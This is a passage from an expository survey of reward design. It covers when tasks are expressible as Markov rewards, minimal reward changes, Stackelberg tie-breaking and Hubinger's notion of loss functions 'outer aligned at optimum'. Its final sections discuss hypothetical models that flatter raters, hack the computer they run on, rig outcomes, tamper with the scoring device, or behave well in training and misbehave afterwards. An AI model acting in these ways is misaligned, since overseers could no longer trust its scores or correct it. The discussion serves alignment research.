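Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's score is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Once these visit frequencies are known, every condition on the scores is a linear condition on the rewards. For the equal criterion, the procedure works as follows:

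1. List the acceptable policies and the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visit frequencies of all these policies.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same score, and every fringe policy to score at least ε less.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards work. Otherwise no reward function does.

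The procedure can ignore policies outside the fringe. Any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without lowering its score. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, such a path to it from an acceptable policy would have to cross the fringe, where the score falls. When the vacuum's owner rejects only round-the-clock cleaning, that policy is the only one in the fringe. If the other three policies have equal scores, it must have the same score too, so ε can't be positive.

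The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the input includes a list of every acceptable policy. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, too many for a designer to realistically examine one by one. The procedure also works only if any number can be a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many possible rewards is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always solves it.

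Abel and colleagues used the procedure to estimate how often random sets of policies are expressible in small environments, most with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting some sets were not expressible, and the range criterion could be met more often than the equal one. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose, but Skalse and Abate's rule gives a reason to expect the trend with more different policies. Two policies that differ in five states create 30 new combinations, all of which would also have to be acceptable, whereas two that differ in only one state create none.

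Designers usually start from a principle, so random sets of policies are a poor guide to what they want. "Never move towards the fire" forbids certain actions in certain states, whatever the system does elsewhere, so a reward can match it exactly. Under "clean once a day" or "always move in the same direction", the right action in one state depends on the action in another, so a Markov reward can't match these principles exactly.

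In another experiment, Abel and colleagues trained a simple learning algorithm on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where a move went sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, these policies make a safe sideways move and rely on slipping to make progress. With the procedure's reward, the algorithm quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different policies. The comparison shows that the procedure works, but the procedure's reward had an advantage because it was designed using detailed knowledge of the policies the algorithm was supposed to find.

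### A geometric test

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a test that doesn't require solving for the rewards. It treats the visit frequencies of a policy as the coordinates of a point. For the robot, the points are:

| Policy (day, night) | Dock by day | Clean by day | Dock at night | Clean at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, clean | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
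| Clean, dock | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Dock, dock | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Clean, clean | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For two points, it is the line segment between them. Miura shows that some reward function puts every good policy at or above a threshold and every bad one below it if and only if the convex hulls of the good policies' points and the bad policies' points do not overlap.

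If the owner wants exactly one cleaning a day, the good policies are the first two in the table. Their average is (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), which is also the average of the two bad policies. The hulls of the two groups meet at that point, so no reward can separate them. If only round-the-clock cleaning is bad, the hulls don't meet, because that policy's point is not an average of the other three. A reward can then separate good from bad, as the range criterion requires. However, no reward satisfies the equal criterion.

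The "only if" part holds because the score of an average of points is the average of their scores. If all good policies score at least 5, so does every average of their points, and if all bad policies score less than 5, so does every average of theirs. The two sets of averages therefore cannot share a point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same fact in the opposite problem, inferring a reward from behaviour. If one demonstrator scores within 2 of the optimum under some reward and another scores within 4, an equal mixture of their behaviour scores within 3.

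Several rewards together can pick out sets of policies that a single reward can't. In Miura's method, a designer sets a minimum for each reward and accepts the policies that meet all the minimums. For the robot, one reward could give 1 for each cleaning and another −1, with minimums of 2 and −8. The discounted total of cleanings then has to be between 2 and 8. The two good policies, which clean once a day, have totals of 5.26 and 4.74, so they pass. Always docking gives 0 and cleaning around the clock gives 10, so both fail. Miura proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards and minimums accepts exactly that set, as long as no good policy has the same visit frequencies as a bad one. It may take as many rewards as there are bad policies.

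This solution changes the learner's task from maximising a score to meeting several minimums, and unwanted randomised policies can still meet them. A robot that tosses a coin in every period has a total of 5 and meets the minimums, although on many days it cleans twice or not at all. Adding more rewards can't exclude it, because its point is exactly the average of the two good policies' points.

### When one acceptable policy is enough

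These failures affect designers who want to rank all acceptable policies equally, or at least above all unacceptable ones. The all-optima requirement is much weaker. If the designer can name one acceptable deterministic policy, she can give a reward of 1 whenever the system takes the action that policy would take, and 0 otherwise. The named policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can earn. A policy that takes a different action in any state it visits earns less, so the only optima are the named policy and any others that behave identically in every situation that arises.

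The owner who wants one cleaning a day could name the policy "clean by day, dock at night". Under the resulting reward, this policy scores 10, cleaning around the clock scores 5.26, always docking scores 4.74 and cleaning only at night scores 0. The only optimum is therefore acceptable. Cleaning only at night is also acceptable and gets the lowest score, but she doesn't need it to be optimal. The reward meets the all-optima requirement for this set of acceptable policies, although no reward meets either of Abel and colleagues' criteria for the same set.

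If the reward can depend on actions, a designer who wants one particular policy doesn't even need to know how the environment works. Abel and colleagues prove that when rewards depend only on the state, a task can be expressible in each of two environments although no single reward works in both. In effect, their example has two rooms and two buttons, and the robot should press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one environment, button 1 keeps the robot in place and button 2 moves it to the other room. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. Under the right policy, the robot ends up staying in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second, so no reward that depends only on the room works for both. A reward of 1 for pressing the right button does work in both, because it rewards the action rather than its result. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are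 similar cases for rewards that depend on actions, but the task in such a case can't be a single policy.

In implementation theory, accepting fewer outcomes only sometimes makes implementation possible. It could not help Solomon, who already accepted only one outcome in each state. A reward designer with one learner can always narrow her set of acceptable policies to one. If that policy is deterministic, some reward makes it the only optimum, provided she ignores differences between policies that never show up in behaviour.

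Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" when a task is a single desired policy. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training often can't find the optimum in complex environments, and the designer then depends on how the reward ranks the policies that training does find. This is a serious objection to relying on the all-optima requirement alone. With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes wrong in a state it first reaches after 50 steps, and earns no reward from then on, can score only about 0.05 less than the acceptable optimum's 10 points. Widening that margin has its own drawbacks.

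But asking for a complete ranking may rule out sensible goals. Suppose the designer wants to rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only in degenerate cases, such as when the speed and safety rewards rank all policies identically. Any single reward would have to be a weighted sum of the two, and if speed has any positive weight, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety.

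### What is left of Maskin's problem

Someone who can write down an acceptable action for every state has little reason to train a system, since she could program it to take those actions. Maskin makes a similar point about governments. If a government knew which public goods were best, it could achieve the optimum by passing a law, a mechanism he describes as trivial. An auctioneer who knew which bidder valued an object most could give it to that bidder. Implementation theory is interesting because designers usually lack this knowledge.

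The same is true of reward design. A designer who wants a sorting program rewards the system for passing tests, not for reproducing a known program line by line, because she can recognise a correctly sorted list without having a program that sorts. This reward specifies results and leaves the system to find a policy that achieves them, so she has to consider every policy that does, including a table of memorised answers.

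However, the two designers are missing different information. The energy authority knows all four possible outcomes and which it would choose for any given customer preferences, but it doesn't know what those preferences are. A reward designer doesn't have to discover an idealised learner's preferences, because her reward function defines them. But she doesn't know which policies score highest or whether she would approve of them. Maskin monotonicity compares what the designer wants under different preferences the participants might have, so it places no restriction on a single learner with a fixed reward.

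Maskin's problem returns when the right outcome depends on something that only the learner can observe. Suppose Alice is the energy authority's only customer, and the authority still wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. With one participant and no payments, a mechanism is just a menu. The authority decides which sources to offer, and Alice takes her favourite. The menu has to include both oil and gas, but Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she never takes oil. If Bob were the only customer, he would never take gas, because he prefers oil to gas in both states. With both as customers, the authority can learn the state, because it can arrange the outcomes so that one of them gains by contradicting a false claim.

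A coding system that reports on its own work is in Alice's position. Suppose the designer can't tell whether a program sorts or only looks up answers, and she gives more reward to programs that the system describes as sorting routines. The description earns the same reward whether it is true or false, so training gives the system no reason to describe a lookup table honestly. Maskin's mechanism for three participants can reward a whistle-blower who objects to a false agreement, but here the system is the only participant, so no one else can object to its report.

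Evidence can replace some of what a second witness provides. Banerjee and colleagues show that a slight difference in evidence can be enough for a planner to treat two states differently. In their building project example, it is enough that one participant can prove the environmental threat is high when it is. But their result is for two or more participants. A builder on his own could withhold any evidence that would shrink his project. To get it, the government would have to pay him at least as much as he loses by revealing it, every time, whereas with two participants it only has to threaten payments.

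A reward designer can collect evidence herself by testing the system on new cases, but the tests can't distinguish between policies that behave identically in all of those cases. She could also train a second system and reward it for finding cases in which the first one fails. The second system would then gain by exposing a false claim, but the two systems would be playing a game, so she would have to check the game's equilibria.

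## What it costs to make every near-optimal policy acceptable

A reward designer may already have a reward function that measures something she values, such as deliveries completed, but that also rewards behaviour she would reject. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied how to change such a reward function as little as possible so that every near-optimal policy is acceptable.

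### One state and two actions

Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly chooses between crossing a lawn, which earns a reward of 10, and taking a path, which earns 9. Its owner wants it to take the path, and she wants the path's reward to exceed the lawn's by 1. She could either raise the path's reward by 2, to 11, or cut the lawn's by 2, to 8.

Banihashem and colleagues measure the cost of a new reward function by its straight-line distance from the old one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Splitting the change between the two actions lowers this cost. If the path earns 10 and the lawn 9, the cost is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, instead of 2. This is the minimum, because the two changes must add up to 2 and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The cost can represent the extra incentives a designer has to pay, or the risk of detection if the "designer"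 is an attacker tampering with someone else's reward.

The margin has a higher cost in states that the robot rarely visits. Suppose the choice between lawn and path arises in a state that accounts for only 1% of the robot's discounted time, whatever it does. A reward difference of 1 in that state changes the robot's overall score by only 0.01, so a margin of 1 in the score requires a reward difference of 100. The solution with the lowest cost, about 71, gives a reward of 59.5 for the path and −40.5 for the lawn.

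### The general problem

Let R₀ be the original reward function and R the new one. The score ρ(π, R) is the discounted total from the previous section multiplied by 1 − γ, so a policy that earns 10 at every step scores 10. The designer chooses R to minimise

max over π in OPT(R) of [ ‖R − R₀‖ − λ ρ(π, R₀) ],

subject to the condition that every policy in OPT(R) is acceptable.

OPT(R) is the set of deterministic policies that score less than ε below the best score under R, where ε is the required margin. The first term in the brackets is the cost of changing the reward, and the second is the policy's score under the original reward, weighted by a λ that the designer chooses. The maximum makes the problem pessimistic, because when several policies are close to optimal, the designer assumes the system will adopt the one that scores worst under the original reward.

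A policy is acceptable if it takes a permitted action in every state it visits. Its actions in other states don't matter, so a robot's policy can be acceptable even if it would cross the lawn from a corner the robot never reaches. As long as at least one acceptable policy exists, some reward function makes every near-optimal policy acceptable. The designer can reward the actions of that one policy, as in the previous section, and make the reward large enough to create the margin. The only remaining question is how much she has to change the reward function.

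The guarantee covers only deterministic policies. If avoiding the lawn earns 10 and crossing it earns 9, a robot that crosses on a random 10% of trips averages 9.9. That is within 1 of the optimum, but the owner would reject this policy. She would need a separate reason to expect that training won't produce it.

### Why a set of policies is harder than one

If the designer has one target policy in mind, its score must be at least ε higher than that of every policy that behaves differently. Scores are linear in the rewards, so if two reward functions meet this condition, their average does too. Problems with this property are usually easy to solve, and Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a reward function with near-minimal cost for a single target.

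Accepting more policies gives the designer more freedom, but the average of two solutions may no longer be a solution. Suppose the lawn earns 10 and the left and right paths each earn 9. One solution raises the left path to 10 and lowers the lawn to 9, and another does the same with the right path. Each solution puts one path ahead of the lawn by 1, but their average gives both paths 9.5 and the lawn 9, a margin of only 0.5. The designer therefore has to choose which acceptable policy to promote. With two permitted actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million such policies.

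When actions don't affect which state comes next, she can make this decision separately in each state, and the problem is easy. Otherwise it is NP-hard, even if she ignores performance by setting λ to 0. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to tell cases that cost at most some amount from cases that cost more than that amount times

(|S| × |A|)^((1 − p)/2),

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and p any constant between 0 and 1. With 10,000 combinations of state and action and p = 0.1, the factor is about 63.

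The proof turns a known puzzle into a reward design problem. Given 300 items and a list of bundles of three, the puzzle is to find 100 bundles that together contain every item. Each item becomes a state with a tempting unacceptable action, and the acceptable actions lead to the bundles that contain the item. If the designer raises a bundle's reward by 1, the acceptable action becomes good enough for all three of its items. A solution to the puzzle therefore gives her a reward function with a cost of √100 = 10. She can't raise every bundle's reward, because in one further state the unacceptable action leads to a random bundle and would become too attractive. Each item's state also has many copies, so dealing with the items one at a time has a high cost. A method that always found a reward function with nearly the lowest cost would therefore solve the puzzle.

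This is a worst-case result, so a designer's own problem may be easier. Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a stricter one, in which the designer picks one acceptable policy and makes every policy that behaves differently fall short of it by ε. The solution still satisfies the original condition but may cost more than necessary. Suppose two acceptable paths earn 10 each and the lawn earns 9.5. To create a margin of 1 over the lawn, the designer can raise one path to 10.25 and lower the lawn to 9.25, at a cost of 0.35. In the stricter version, the designer must also make the other path fall short by 1, even though it is acceptable, and the cost doubles to 0.71. The stricter problem is also NP-hard, but it lets the designer search over policies instead of reward functions.

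### Bounds on the cost

Let Δ be the difference in original score between the best policy and the best acceptable one, and let Φ be the cost of the new reward plus λ times the loss of original score. For the stricter problem, Banihashem and colleagues prove that

(λ + (1 − γ)/2) Δ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ) Δ + (ε/μ) √(|S| × |A|),

where μ is the smallest share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it visits. In the first lawn example, with λ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the bounds are 0.05 and 2.41, and the true value is 1.41.

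The upper bound has two parts because the designer has to offset the advantage of unacceptable behaviour and then create the margin. In the lawn example, each accounts for half of the cost. If the best policy is already acceptable, Δ is zero and only the margin part remains. That part of the bound can be very loose. With a margin of 0.1, 25 states, four actions and a least-visited state that is occupied 1% of the time, it equals 100.

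A second pair of bounds replaces Δ with a measure based on single decisions. A policy's worst decision is the action that loses most, compared with acting optimally, in any state the policy visits. The measure uses the acceptable policy whose worst decision loses least. An algorithm called QGreedy finds this policy efficiently.

### A search for cheaper policies

Their main algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, combines the two perspectives:

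1. Start with the acceptable policy that has the highest original score, and estimate the cost of making it the target.
2. Go through the states it visits, beginning with those where its action loses most compared with acting optimally.
3. For each state, ban the current action and find the best acceptable policy that remains.
4. If that policy gives a lower value of cost minus λ times original score, adopt it, keep the ban and return to step 2.
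5. When no ban brings an improvement, output the reward function that makes the current policy the target.

The search has to end because each new ban removes policies. Its result is never worse than the starting policy, but it can miss a better policy that it could reach only through a worse one.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small simulated worlds, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, reaching the goal earned 20, every other action earned −1, and moving to the edge of a cliff was unacceptable. In the second, three goals earned 50, 10 and 5, but the designer ruled out the action leading to the 50-point goal because she feared someone could hack it. In the third, the agent earned 10 for each action on grass that the designer wanted to protect, and 50 at either of two goals. The table gives cost minus original score, so lower numbers are better.

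| Environment | Best acceptable policy as target | QGreedy's policy as target | Constrain&Optimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked action | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

Targeting the original optimum would have given 0.27, −2.04 and −9.54, but that policy was unacceptable in all three worlds. Near the cliff, QGreedy's policy moved back and forth between the starting square and the one below it and never reached the goal. This behaviour was acceptable but useless, so the designer's objective has to include performance.

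The algorithm lowered its total partly by accepting worse performance. In the second world, it directed the agent to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10 because that required a smaller change to the rewards. A designer who can change the reward function freely has no reason to accept this trade and should give performance a much larger weight. The experiments compared the algorithm only with simpler methods, so they don't show how close it came to the true optimum. The algorithm also works only when the designer can list every state, which rules out most modern AI systems.

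### Which way a tie goes

The owner of the delivery robot could reduce the cost by leaving out the margin. If she sets the reward to 9.5 for both the path and the lawn, the cost is only 0.71, but taking the path and crossing the lawn are both optimal. An optimistic designer assumes that the robot will break the tie in her favour, and a pessimistic one assumes that it won't.

The pessimist needs to add only a small margin. A margin of m costs (1 + m)/√2, so a margin of 0.01 raises the cost from 0.707 to 0.714. If any positive margin is enough, no solution has the minimum cost, because halving the margin always reduces the cost. Banihashem and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing ε in advance.

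Economists make the same distinction in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one he breaks them against her. Suppose a manager announces how often she will inspect a worker. Effort costs him 1, and she will fine him 4 if she catches him shirking, so he is willing to work if she inspects at least 25% of the time. Inspections are costly, so an optimistic manager chooses exactly 25%, where he is indifferent between working and shirking. At 26% he strictly prefers to work, and the extra inspections cost her almost nothing.

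Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, explain why this example is typical. Von Stengel and Zamir had shown that in almost all finite games, a leader can get as close as she likes to her optimistic payoff even if ties go against her. Bulinski and colleagues prove that the optimistic strategy itself can still be fragile. If all payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader's best strategy is safe if it involves no randomisation, and otherwise leaves the follower with an equally good response that hurts the leader. Ties are common because the leader creates them by cutting her inspections until the worker is only just willing to work. The robot's owner also creates ties when she looks for the cheapest reward.

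A small adjustment doesn't always help. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018), Guo, Gan and colleagues describe a guard whose patrol routes each cover several targets, so she can't reduce protection at one target without affecting others. Under the optimistic calculation, her payoff is −1/3. But no slight change to her patrols makes the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants him to choose, and the best payoff she can guarantee with a similar plan is about −2/3. A quite different plan guarantees about −1/2. The paper also discusses targets that give the attacker the same payoff whatever the guard does, so she can't influence which of them he chooses.

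A reward designer with one learner can always break a tie between two behaviours if her reward can depend on a difference between them. Suppose an acceptable policy ties with some unacceptable ones for the highest score, and she adds a bonus b whenever the system takes the action that the acceptable policy would take. That policy's score rises by b. A policy that acts differently for 20% of its discounted time gains only 0.8b, so it falls behind by at least 0.2b, however small b is. But if the robot's reward depends only on when it arrives, and both routes take equally long, any bonus for arriving on time goes to both routes and the tie remains.

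Such a tie is equally fragile in the other direction. If the designer accidentally sets the reward for crossing the lawn 0.001 too high, crossing it becomes the only optimum. A tiny bonus also helps little if training stops at a policy slightly below the optimum, which is why a larger margin is needed. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a leader who prepares for the worst response that leaves the follower less than δ short of its best payoff. Under a mild condition, the leader's payoff approaches the optimistic one as δ shrinks to zero. But for any fixed δ above zero, even approximating her best strategy closely is NP-hard, whereas the optimistic problem is easy to solve.

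### Making an equilibrium unique

With several learners, the unwanted solution may be a strict equilibrium, like joint shirking in the workers' contracts, which a tiny bonus won't remove. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (2024) extends the optimistic and pessimistic views to this case by defining the best and worst overall payoff across all Nash equilibria. A designer can also try to make these two payoffs equal by leaving only one equilibrium.

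Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2011) considers an outsider who can't change a game's rules but can promise the players extra payments. In its example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider, and a provider slows down if both agents use it. The table gives agent 1's payoff first, with the outsider's promises in brackets.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
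|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses fast | 3, 3 (plus 10 for agent 1) | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 (plus 10 for agent 2) |

Without the promises, there are two equilibria in which the agents use different providers, and they may fail to coordinate on either. With the promises, agent 1 does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore chooses the fast provider, agent 2 chooses the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing.

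Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price for getting players to choose a particular combination of strategies is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. This price is zero exactly when the combination is already a Nash equilibrium. Their general result assumes that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. Finding the lowest price becomes NP-hard if the outsider will accept any combination from a set. Banihashem and colleagues found the same difference between targeting one policy and accepting any policy from a set.

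Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change to the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game that makes a target pair of strategies, which may be randomised, the only equilibrium. No Markov reward can make a single learner strictly prefer to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but this is the only equilibrium when two players compete. A target is the unique equilibrium if each player is indifferent among the actions the target uses and does strictly worse with any other, and if the equations that express this indifference have only one solution. In a one-round game, suitable payoffs exist exactly when the target uses the same number of actions for each player and the designer's desired average payoff lies strictly within the limits on individual payoffs.

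A designer may also have to choose rewards from a short list, such as letter grades or whole-dollar wages. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two grades are enough when the players' interests needn't conflict. The designer gives each player the higher grade for the target action and the lower grade for anything else, whatever the others do. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer needs three grades. A fixed list also sets the smallest possible margin, which is one step on the scale.

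For games with any number of players, Han and colleagues compute the smallest change that makes every target action strictly dominant. Strict dominance excludes all other equilibria, including coarse correlated ones, but it may require a larger change than making the target equilibrium unique. One of their example games has a single equilibrium even though one player's equilibrium action isn't strictly dominant.

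These methods let each player's payoff depend on what that player did. If the designer sees only a joint result, as in Winter's two-worker project, she has to pay the extra amount that his model requires for a unique equilibrium.

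## Loss functions whose optimal models are all aligned

The all-optima requirement also appears in AI safety research. Researchers usually train neural networks with a loss function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so its optima are the models with the lowest loss. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every possible model that performs optimally on it is aligned, meaning that the model is at least trying to do what people want.

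### The definition and full implementation

Let L(M) be the loss of a model M, and L\* the lowest loss that any model achieves. Hubinger allows any function from inputs to outputs as a possible model. The loss function is outer aligned at optimum if, for every M,

L(M) = L\* implies that M is aligned.

Let O be the set of optimal models and A the set of aligned ones. Partial implementation requires O and A to have a model in common, and full implementation requires O = A. Hubinger's condition, the all-optima requirement, is O ⊆ A.

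Economists who use the intermediate condition also require at least one equilibrium to exist, but Hubinger's definition doesn't require an optimal model to exist. Suppose a program that prints n correct digits of π has a loss of 1/n. Another program can always print more digits, so no program is optimal. The loss function therefore meets the definition automatically, even if many programs also delete the user's files.

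Hubinger considered a stricter standard, which would require the loss to equal the designers' true goal up to constants, but thought it nearly impossible to meet. Such a loss would rank all models correctly, which is what Skalse and Abate want a reward to do. Hubinger's definition requires only that the optimal models be aligned.

The word "outer" comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) summarises outer alignment as a match between the training objective and human values, and inner alignment as a match between the training objective and the objective the trained model has learned to pursue. The 2019 definition did not specify what counts as a match for outer alignment, and Hubinger proposed the condition on optima to try to settle this.

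His condition concerns what a model is trying to do, so an aligned model may make honest mistakes. This matters for a model trained to imitate people, because a perfect imitation repeats their errors. But defining alignment by intent also makes it harder to check. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that someone who observes only an AI system's behaviour cannot see its actual utility function, though a close correlation between that function and the observed one could still bound what the system does in new situations.

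### Why the optimum matters if training never reaches it

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective. It would succeed only with unlimited capacity, perfect data and enough computing power to find the best solution, and none of these conditions holds in practice. Hubinger accepts that training never reaches the optimum in practice, but gives two reasons for studying it.

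It makes sense to look for a good loss function without knowing which training method will be used with it in ten years, partly because loss functions outlast training methods. For example, researchers still train models to classify images, but they soon replaced the simple networks they first used with better designs.

His other reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise it. If raters score an assistant's answers, a weak assistant can raise its score only by answering better, but a more capable one may learn to flatter the raters. Hubinger argues that making every optimum aligned almost rules out two forms of this problem, one in which the correlation between the score and the goal fails at extreme values and another in which raising the score does nothing for the goal. Two other forms, selecting for noise that happens to raise the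 score and deliberate gaming by a model with other aims, would disappear in the limit but could still occur before it.

Even if every optimal model is aligned, a harmful model's loss could be very close to the minimum. Suppose today's model is harmless and has a loss of 0.2, a harmful model has a loss of 0.001, and only an aligned model reaches zero. The loss function is outer aligned at optimum, but better training may replace the harmless model with the harmful one. Preventing this would require every harmful model's loss to exceed the minimum by more than the error that remains after training.

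### Imitating a tree of people

Hubinger's main candidate for a loss function that qualifies is imitative amplification. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the process:

1. A person answers a question with help from the current model.
2. Training adjusts the model to imitate the answer that the person and the model produced together.
3. The person answers further questions with help from the improved model, and the process repeats.

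For example, someone deciding whether a town needs a second bridge might ask the model to estimate the traffic and the cost. At first the model is little help. Later it answers these questions roughly as a person with a model's help would, so its answers reflect the work of several people. With infinite data, model size and training time, it would imitate an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

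Hubinger argues that the designers know what this optimum is, because it consists of people they can select and instruct. The loss works like the reward function in the vacuum example that rewarded the robot for taking the action a specified policy would take. But here the designers don't have to write the policy down in advance, because people supply its actions one question at a time.

The optimum is harder to describe if training instead maximises a person's approval of the model's answers. The tree then contains models that try to win the approval of whoever reads their answers, and people's approval can be gamed. The person could write down her own answer first and then rate how close the model came. Hubinger doubts that this would solve the problem, since seeing the model's answer may still influence the person's rating.

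Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. This should expose some bad arguments, but Hubinger thinks a false claim may still be easier to defend than a true one. His more basic objection is that nobody knows what perfect play in debate would look like, so nobody can establish that it would be aligned.

An optimum that consists of people isn't necessarily aligned either. Readers pointed out that human societies often do things that no single member would choose, and that people in the tree might have to search for highly approved answers to solve hard problems, which would bring back the problem with approval. They also noted that designers can make the tree safe by telling everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, which Hubinger agreed was a good point. His claim is therefore informative only if the tree is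 also capable enough to be useful.

In the same overview, Hubinger discusses training agents together in an environment that rewards cooperation and following instructions. He treats whether the optimal behaviour is aligned as an outer alignment question, and the risk of reaching another, "potentially perverse" equilibrium as an inner alignment question. An economist would count the perverse equilibrium as a fault in the mechanism.

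### Two models with the same answers

A commenter objected that almost no loss function could meet Hubinger's definition. Let M be an optimal model for answering questions, and let M′ be a copy that hacks the computer it runs on before giving the same answer. A loss that depends only on the answers gives both models the same score, so M′ is also optimal but not aligned. The same argument applies if M′ does harm only within its own computation, for instance by simulating minds that suffer. The commenter later conceded that a loss function might meet the definition if it depended on something besides the output, such as a penalty for complexity.

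Hubinger agreed that, strictly speaking, a loss function is outer aligned relative to a class of models. He said he had used the class of all functions because it was general, although it was obviously too large. He also said he would count every channel through which a model receives or sends information as part of its inputs and outputs, which makes hacking the computer an output.

We can test the reply about channels by writing a model's output as a pair (y, s), where y is its answer and s is everything else it does to its surroundings. M produces (y, nothing) and M′ produces (y, hack). These are different functions, so the definition can treat one as aligned and the other as unaligned. But if the loss depends only on y, both models still have the same loss. The delivery robot's owner had the same problem when she rewarded only its arrival time. To give the two models different losses,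 the designer has to measure s and penalise it. An imitation loss could do this in principle by comparing everything the model does with everything the person does.

Counting every channel also gives the model new ways to lower its loss. Suppose it predicts a fair coin, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. An honest model can do no better than p = 0.5, for an average loss of about 0.69. A model that can rig the coin to land heads can predict heads with certainty and get a loss of zero. The honest model is no longer optimal, so even partial implementation fails. Alex Turner argues more broadly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that any scoring procedure has to run on some physical device, so a model that can act on the world can always raise its score further by tampering with the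 device.

The reply about model classes avoids both problems by assumption. If the only candidates are programs that do a fixed series of calculations and return an answer, none of them can hack a computer or rig a coin, and a loss that depends only on answers may have only aligned optimal models. But the guarantee then depends on keeping the trained system within that class, which is a matter of computer security rather than the loss function. Restricting the class also doesn't rule out harm within the calculations. A penalty for each step of computation would make M′ score worse than M, since M′ takes extra steps, but a different harmful program might take fewer steps than either.

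Hubinger's replies therefore show that the definition is not impossible to satisfy, but not that any particular loss function satisfies it. The claim for imitation depends on either measuring side effects or ruling them out.

### Memorised answers and infinite data

The memorised table from the sorting example is a problem for Hubinger's definition too, because such a table is optimal on any finite set of questions. Hubinger's later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* revised the definition to cover all models that perform optimally "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". According to a footnote, this means the model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters.

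A commenter replied that any model encounters only a finite number of data points, so memorising them would still be enough. The commenter suggested requiring optimal answers to everything the model *could* encounter, but Hubinger declined because this would be harder to define and stronger than he needed. He requires optimal answers only to the inputs the model actually receives, including those it receives after deployment.

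Suppose a sorting program receives 20 lists in training and 980 afterwards. Under Hubinger's rule, a table with only the 20 training answers is no longer optimal, but a table with all 1,000 answers is. The complete table never makes a mistake, so a designer who judges programs by what they do has no reason to reject it. However, the definition requires a model to be trying to do what people want, and a table isn't trying to do anything. Another commenter noted that if memorising never counts as aligned, no objective can be outer aligned. Hubinger could count the complete table as aligned because it never does harm, but alignment would then depend on what a model does rather than on its aims.

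The designer also can't check this condition during training, because she doesn't know which 980 lists will arrive. A model that behaves well in training but plans to misbehave later can't be distinguished from an optimal one until it misbehaves. Under Hubinger's definition, such a model is not optimal, because it must eventually give a bad answer to an input the definition covers. He therefore classifies this kind of deception as a failure of inner alignment, not outer alignment.

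Critics asked which distribution the infinite data should come from, since a situation that is rare in training may be common in use. Hubinger replied that for models that answer questions, the distribution doesn't matter if every answer has to be optimal. For reinforcement learning, he required the policy to be optimal in the environment where the system is deployed. He acknowledged that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. Turner added that a learner's own choices affect which data it gets. For example, someone who likes candy and avoids dentists never finds out what a visit to the dentist would be like.

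### One aligned policy that earns more

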